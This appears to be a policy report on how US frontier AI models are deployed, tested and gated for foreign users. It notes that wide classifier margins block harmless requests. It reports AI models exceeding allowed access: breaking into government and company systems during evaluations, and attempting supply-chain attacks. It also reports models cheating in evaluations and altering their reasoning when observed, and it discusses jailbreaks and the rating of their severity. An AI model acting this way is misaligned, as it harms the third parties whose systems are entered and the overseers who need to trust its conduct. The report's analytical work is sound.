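# Deploying US frontier AI models abroad: security safeguards and international trust

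## How US frontier models reach foreign users, and what those users have to trust

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it loses that label once clearly better ones appear. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, the US developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. The think tank adds that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models. Banks, ministries and software firms around the world use the American models, and since 2026 the US government has treated access to them as a matter of national security. A foreign user therefore depends on a US company and, through it, on the US government. The degree of dependence is mostly determined by where the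 model runs and who holds its weights.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough machines can run the model without its developer. When developers offer a model as a commercial service, they usually add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier runs alongside the model on the operator's machines, so someone who obtains only the weights can run the model without it.

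### Four ways to deploy a model abroad

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model as a service from the United States. A customer in Lisbon sends a prompt over the internet, the developer's machines compute the answer, and the weights never leave the developer's control. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Data residency* describes separate settings for where the model runs and where data is stored. By default, the model may run in any region with capacity. A customer can restrict it to the United States for 1.1 times the standard price, but cannot restrict it to Europe or Asia. Data can be stored only in the United States.

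The developer of such a service can see the traffic. For its strongest models, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*, and longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. Automated systems check the stored text for misuse. The developer can also switch the service off for one customer or for all of them. Customers cannot copy the weights, but they can imitate the model by training another one on its answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

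A US company can also run the model in a data centre abroad. OpenAI lets eligible business customers store their content in a chosen region and, in some places, have the model run there, according to its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. Anthropic serves foreign regions through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, and its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists these options by region.

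In each region where Amazon offers Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, Amazon staff run a separate account for each developer and copy that developer's software into it. The developer cannot enter the account, so it sees neither prompts nor answers, according to *Data protection* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The customer now has to trust Amazon, which holds a working copy of the model and can suspend the customer's access. For Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, Amazon stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. Where the text is stored matters to customers with data-location rules. If they let Amazon spread requests across regions, the stored text stays in whichever region handled the request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

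A company can also install the weights on machines that belong to the customer or a local partner, which puts them further from the developer's reach. Google does this with its Gemini models. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a connected version, for which Google manages the software on the customer's hardware, and an "air-gapped" version with no outside connection. Early adopters include three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

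Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says that in the connected version, prompts and answers can stay on the customer's premises. The model weights are there too, so the customer could normally copy them. To prevent this, Google uses confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data and weights encrypted in use so that the machine's operator cannot read them. Google Cloud pairs this with remote attestation, which lets a machine prove to a distant party that it is running the approved software.

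VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) gives more detail on a disconnected machine sold by Cirrascale, a US partner of Google. The weights are stored only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and tampering disables the machine. Both claims come from Cirrascale's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in them. If they are true, the customer has the weights but cannot extract them. Because the machine is disconnected, Google could not send it a stop command, but it could withhold the next version, which arrives over a brief private connection or on a replacement server.

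Some arrangements fall between a US-run data centre and a customer's own machines. OpenAI, for example, planned a 2026 launch for German public employees on Delos Cloud, which belongs to the German company SAP and runs on Microsoft's Azure.

The last way is to publish the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of a model once anyone can download it. Only the organisation running a copy needs to see the data, anyone can make further copies, and nobody can switch them all off. Users can modify the model for their own tasks, and they can also remove its safeguards. The leading US developers do not release the weights of their strongest models, so users who choose this independence give up some capability. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites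 a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Many of the open-weight competitors are Chinese.

### What a foreign user has to trust

Companies that build their work around a model need it to stay available. In June 2026, US export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals, took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) starts from this episode. The law firm HSF Kramer now tells businesses to review their supplier contracts and plan for the sudden loss of AI they cannot work without. Governments have the same worry and discuss it as AI sovereignty, which means a country's ability to use and control AI without depending on a foreign government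 or company. An air-gapped machine or an open-weight model protects against losing access much better than a service run from California.

Confidentiality is harder to settle, because developers have a safety reason for keeping data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts that each look harmless, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern. It also acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Under the alternative Anthropic announced in September 2026, the data is stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems still scan it, but they send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee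 needs to read the data.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a different design, in which its systems send the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts and answers. Both designs suit a bank that does not want the developer's staff to read its files. They do less for a foreign ministry worried about US jurisdiction, because the storage services that Anthropic gives as examples belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all US companies.

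Foreign users also have to trust the model's own conduct. A model might do something its user neither asked for nor noticed, either because somebody built the behaviour in or because training produced it by accident. The publicly known incidents of 2026 are of the second kind. In July, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments. Both governments are US allies, and they may never have bought the models that entered their systems. The same month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers.

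None of the four deployment methods removes this risk. A buyer with readable weights can test the model for as long as it likes, which helps, but nobody can yet predict everything a model will do from its weights. Tom's Hardware describes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes recognised that it was being observed and changed its written reasoning accordingly, which makes even lengthy testing less conclusive.

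Fourth, foreign users have to trust that they will hear before attackers do when a developer finds that its model can break into common software or that a jailbreak defeats the safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave to a few dozen selected organisations in April 2026, reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems, which are also in use abroad. It is unclear whether a foreign government may examine such a model early. The Trump administration has not published its framework for releasing the strongest models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments.

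A buyer cannot easily get continuity, confidentiality, misuse monitoring and quick fixes together. Running a model on a disconnected machine protects continuity and confidentiality, but the developer cannot spot misuse on that machine and is slower to replace a model that turns out to be flawed. If the model's weights are open, the developer may have no list of customers to warn.

### What the US government wants

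Washington has three aims that partly conflict. One is to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries, which is the purpose of the usual export controls on advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule extended these controls to Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries. The June controls on Anthropic's models were broader, covering every foreign national, including those from allied countries.

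The US government also wants to secure American systems first. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category called covered frontier models, whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. (Anthropic's "Covered Models" are a separate category.) Developers may offer such a model to the government up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, the organisations approved to use it ahead of general release. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that agencies should help with defensive tools, but it does not mention allied governments. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to work with industry to give their own staff the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling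 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The US government also wants American AI to sell abroad. The American AI Exports Program offers loans, guarantees and technical help for packages of US chips, models and applications, with the stated hope of reducing the world's reliance on systems from "adversarial nations". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* also says that every package must comply with export controls, so the government promoting the product reserves the power to withdraw it. That power may be justified when a model can break into hospitals and power grids, but it makes the product less valuable to buyers and gives them a reason to consider open-weight models.

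### The bodies involved

- The Commerce Department administers US export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, and also runs the American AI Exports Program.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models; the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered theirs before release since 2024.
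- The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the US electronic intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- ONCD, the Office of the National Cyber Director, is the White House office that coordinates US cybersecurity policy.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests AI models.
- ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.
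- The EU's AI Office may demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under published law, a contrast with the classified American threshold that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank, stresses.

### Dates

- 15 January 2025: the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to manage the worldwide spread of computing power.
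- July 2025: President Trump orders the creation of the American AI Exports Program.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives its Mythos Preview model to a few dozen selected organisations.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 30 June 2026: the Commerce Department lifts those controls.
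- Early August 2026: the administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework for covered frontier models and keeps it unpublished.
- 15 November 2026: the Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule; guidance follows on 1 December.

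## Testing a model and its safeguards before release

A dangerous capability, such as being able to break into hospital networks, is easiest to deal with if testers find it before release, when no customer depends on the model. Testers have to find out what the model can do with its safeguards off, and how hard the safeguards are to get past when they are on. Executive Order 14409 deals almost entirely with what models can do, and the only capability it covers is hacking.

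### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a testing system. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian agency for US cyber defence) lead the group. They had to create a classified benchmark (a set of tests) that measures how well a model can hack, and choose a threshold on it. The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold and so become covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order does not indicate where the threshold lies.

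The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model still in development will count as covered. If it will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may choose those partners together with the government. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a narrow release to partners as the expected next step, before release to the general public. The government's access comes with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These rules matter because a government store of sensitive details about the strongest models would be a target for attackers, a risk the Congressional Research Service raises.

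Section 3 ends with a clause that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits what agencies can build on the section, but it gives developers only partial protection because the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, after learning of a reported jailbreak. A developer that declines the tests breaks no rule, but it knows the government has other powers it can use. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting system de facto licensing.

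Developers that do take part have few ways to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard for designation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers may stay out, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

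### A release calendar for an imagined model

Suppose a US developer plans to release a model named Heron in 2027. Both the model and the dates are invented.

| Date | Step | Who can use Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer asks whether Heron will count as a covered frontier model | The developer's staff |
| 15 February | The NSA director designates it | The developer's staff |
| 1 March | Government testing starts | The developer and the US government |
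| 31 March | Early access starts for trusted partners | The above, plus the selected organisations |
| 30 April | General release | Customers worldwide, unless an export control prevents it |

The order limits only the interval from 1 March to 31 March. It sets no deadline for the designation and no length for the partners' early access. A bank in Lisbon that is not a trusted partner gets Heron 60 days after the US government does. During the last 30 of those days, the partners can use Heron to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

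The wait hurts defenders because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. The UK AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the makers of open-weight models progress on their own schedule, each week the bank waits for Heron shortens its head start over attackers who will use an equivalent open-weight model.

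The order does not mention foreign testing bodies, so the calendar does not include them. The UK AISI's access to models before release has depended on the developer and, since September 2026, also on a dispute with the White House over who tests first.

### CAISI and the unpublished framework

CAISI was testing models well before the order. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) dates the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to 5 May 2026. These agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need this because they learn little about a model's ability to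 attack a network if it refuses to try.

CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After the June export controls, Anthropic also promised government testers early access to the safeguards as well as the model, help from its technical staff, and computing power for their tests (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

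CAISI is small for this job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and by November it had no permanent leader. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

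CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, which matters to foreign governments. In July 2026, they could still read a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trailed the leading closed US models at hacking. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

The framework under the order is no easier for outsiders to examine. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finished it by early August and invited companies to a meeting about it, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The text was still confidential in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The public knows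 that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it and called the process "productive". A foreign customer who hears nothing about a model cannot tell whether it passed, failed or never went through the tests.

### What the tests measure

The simplest hacking tests are "capture the flag" challenges, which test one skill at a time. The tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model has to find it. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the UK AISI's expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model had completed a task at that level a year earlier.

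A cyber range is a more demanding test, a simulated network in which the model has to combine many steps into a whole attack. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps.

Other tests have the model look for unreported flaws in real software and hardware. The security company Irregular ran such a test on two OpenAI models and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, called Elite.

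A developer or government then has to decide which results are serious enough to act on. Under OpenAI's published definition, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this definition. Nobody outside the classified process can compare OpenAI's definition with the NSA's threshold.

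### The UK AISI's Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AISI published results showing that two models released that year had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The institute had spent five months building the range and had expected no 2026 model to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Office work, administration and research have separate systems for managing accounts and permissions. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. AISI did not deliberately leave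 a route for an attacker to find.

Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. The researchers told it to take administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

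| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

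The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, so the result is better evidence about what a model can do once inside a network than about whether it can break in from the internet. AISI will test starting inside and outside the network separately in the next version. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so it differed from most companies' networks in ways that could help or hinder an attacker.

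The test may understate the danger, because bigger budgets, better tools around the model or a human directing it could all improve the results. AISI treats the results as a minimum. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models with comparable ability during 2027.

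OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI published its findings two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The British prime minister had seen them a little earlier, but most foreign governments and customers could already buy the model when they learned of them.

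### Classifiers, the safety margin and false alarms

If a model can do what Astra did, the public's protection depends on the model's safeguards. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to guard against hacking. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

The difficulty is that attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

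- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block them all.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network to test its security, are everyday work for security professionals. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit them to users it can trust.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly help defenders. Many get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
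- Benign uses, such as fixing bugs or installing patches, should get through, and any block is probably a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

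An example with invented numbers shows the price. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The developer can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin: catches 90% of harmful requests, blocks 0.1% of harmless ones | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Wide margin: catches 99% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of harmless ones | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |

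With the wide margin, the classifier blocks 10,098 requests, fewer than 1% of which are harmful. Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one blocks nine more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the nine involve attacks on power grids, but it may not be if a weaker model would have answered them anyway.

A classifier that catches 99% of attempts can still let through more than 1% of attackers, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a developer that sees dozens of blocked requests from one account can close it. The classifier works much better alongside monitoring that links requests over time, which is partly why Anthropic keeps data.

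Some false alarms have involved plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and getting an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic later retuned the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. But after the June jailbreak report, Anthropic trained a new version of the hacking classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would also interrupt more ordinary programming work. A hospital's security team abroad faces the same interruptions as other users, and it may find it harder than a US company to show Anthropic that it can be trusted with fewer restrictions.

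Outsiders cannot easily check how good the safeguards are. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not. Foreign readers are therefore relying on Anthropic's account of the US government's verdict.

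### Rating a jailbreak

Nobody expects classifiers to stop everything. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. In February 2026, the UK AISI introduced an automated technique that attacks the best-defended systems by generating universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it too thinks a fully robust model is probably impossible. Since some jailbreaks will always exist, developers and governments need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones.

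Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on its return from the export controls, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and the total determines its level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

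Suppose that in March a researcher in Rotterdam privately reports a jailbreak of Heron, the imagined model. The jailbreak lets Heron find serious flaws in hospital record systems that no other available model can find. By December, an open-weight model can find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

| Criterion | What the assessor considers | March | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 4, the maximum: it speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | 0, so scoring stops |
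| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | Low: one type of flaw, in several products | – |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the technique into an attack | High: it works within two tries | – |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | 0: it took months of specialist work, and the researcher kept it confidential | – |
| Level | | Above CJS-0; assessors could raise it further because hospitals widely use the software | CJS-0 |

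Heron behaves the same way in both months, but the level falls to zero because attackers no longer need Heron. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but it would not be today because every scanner can find the flaw. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 case, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

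Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible, but the result depends heavily on which tools are chosen. Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models could do what the jailbreak in the June report had made Fable 5 do, which would put that jailbreak at or near the bottom of the company's own scale. The finding may well be right, but the company has an obvious interest in it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the developers whose models it rates will struggle to be credible. It would prefer to move the work to an independent standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws.

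Resilient Cyber also points out that the four criteria leave out where the model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in one that answers customers' questions. Severity scores for software flaws have a similar gap. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recently stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS, the standard score, partly because it doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

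Even with a common scale, a government still has to decide what to do about a high score. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to have a standing process that collects jailbreak reports in one place, rates them and matches the response to the rating, with monthly meetings between CAISI, the NSA and developers. If foreign governments could see the ratings too, they would at least know how serious a jailbreak must be for Washington to consider it grounds for suspending their access.

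### Secret criteria and published ones

There is a reasonable case for keeping the US tests secret. A benchmark that measures serious hacking can reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it worries about most. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless. A Semafor columnist argues that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start on what is coming, for both attack and defence, which should be kept private anyway. He thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

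The same columnist concedes that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody would accept them for medicines or cars. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that people should not have to accept the results of AI solely because they trust institutions. The problem is worse for allies. An American can at least ask a member of Congress to look into the NSA's decision, but a Canadian or German ministry has to trust a government that also wants to sell the model.

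The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model using criteria in an annex to the law. Its AI Office may demand documents and information. If these are not enough, the office may evaluate the model, with or without outside experts, and may ask for access to the model or its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to back these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

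The EU threshold is cruder than the American one is meant to be, because it is based on the computation used to train a model, while the NSA's benchmark tests what the model can do. Developers also know exactly how to stay below the EU threshold. And the Act protects trade secrets, so the AI Office need not publish its evaluations in full. But any government or company can read in the Act who may test a model, on what grounds, and how the developer can object.

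The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for the test questions and detailed results than for facts about the procedure, such as how long a review takes, whether a named model has been through one, and what kinds of ability were tested. The UK AISI's report on Zero Energy covered the design, success rate, cost and errors, and described the attacks in fairly general terms. The US government could publish that much about its own tests at little risk, which would give allies something to judge.

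### What a test before release misses

Some gaps come from the test itself. A tester with a limited budget may stop before the model succeeds, and the UK AISI found that raising the limit on computation changes the measured ability. Results also differ between versions of a model. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved the cyber range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and also solved a second range that no model had solved before. AISI has also found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations, so testers have to read the records of a run before they trust its score.

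Tests also differ from real use. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that a safe test cannot fully reproduce a classified network, a military system or a real crisis. The British intelligence agency GCHQ acknowledges in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* that testing every capability or weakness of an AI system is unrealistic. US testers may never have tried the model with a foreign buyer's local software and languages.

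Because the order's benchmark covers only hacking, a model could fall below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon. In September, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several efforts to use Claude for research that could have led to one. A measure of hacking ability also does not show whether a model will launch attacks without being told to. The UK AISI studied this separately and found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

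Testing can also cause harm. During a routine evaluation at the UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A government that wants to test the strongest models itself has to be able to contain them.

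The largest gap is models that developers use only internally. The order's 30-day period is counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, so it may never start for a model with no planned release. The developer can still ask for a designation but is not required to. The EU AI Act is stricter on this point. Its preamble exempts some models used only for internal processes, but not those with systemic risk, which should always meet the Act's relevant obligations.

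Internal use can still harm people abroad. In July, OpenAI models broke into Australian and Canadian government systems during an internal evaluation. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a new model behaves as intended, before staff may use it, and a bad result can block that use. It also monitors everything its models do when used internally, including their written reasoning. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI designs them, runs them and judges the results without any involvement from the governments whose systems its models entered.

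## Deciding which foreign governments and companies get access, and when

Once testers know what a model can do, someone has to decide who may use it first. The decisions about foreign governments and companies changed several times between April and October 2026. Anthropic made the early ones itself, the Commerce Department overrode them in June, and by July the White House was reportedly approving the lists of who got access.

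### Four ways to draw the line

A gatekeeper can sort applicants by country, organisation, person or purpose. Most real programmes combine at least two of these.

| Basis | What it protects against | How the gatekeeper checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Use by a hostile state and the companies it controls | Company registration, billing address, internet address | Front companies and rented servers hide the real user, and careful defenders in excluded countries get nothing |
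| Organisation | Use by anyone without a defensive need and decent security | A review of the applicant's work, owners and security | One dishonest employee or stolen password is enough, and small organisations struggle to pass the review |
| Person | Hostile agents inside an approved organisation | Passports, employment records, background checks | Nationality is a poor guide to loyalty, and most online services do not record it |
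| Purpose | Misuse by someone who has passed the other checks | Classifiers, stored traffic, permission for particular tasks | Attackers and defenders often make the same requests |

The export controls of 12 June restricted access by nationality, even for foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Such a rule denies access to a German engineer in Texas but not to an American working for a hostile government's front company. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company then changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality.

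Sorting users by purpose is more precise, but it requires someone to see what they are doing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes reviews of an account's conversations to tell a persistent attacker from a security professional. A developer cannot carry out these reviews when the model runs on a disconnected machine.

The gatekeeper also has to choose between releasing a model to everyone at once and releasing it in stages. RUSI traces staged release back to 2019, when OpenAI published successive versions of its GPT-2 model to give people time to study them. If a model can hack, staged release lets the early group repair its systems before attackers have anything comparable. But it can also hurt those who get access later. Once a software maker issues a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code, work out the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.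 A foreign utility outside the early group may first hear of the flaw when the fix appears, which leaves it little time to install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw.

Either the developer or the government can decide who gets access. A developer knows its model and its customers but has a commercial reason to favour its largest customers, while a government knows more about hostile states but has political reasons to favour some applicants. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules an administration could make one US party's national committee a trusted partner and refuse the other's. A government could treat foreign countries the same way, for example by moving a country's power companies down the list during a trade dispute. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

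### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving its strongest hacking model to defenders before attackers have an equivalent. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, which used Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

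On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many makers of software that other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that in most cases a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

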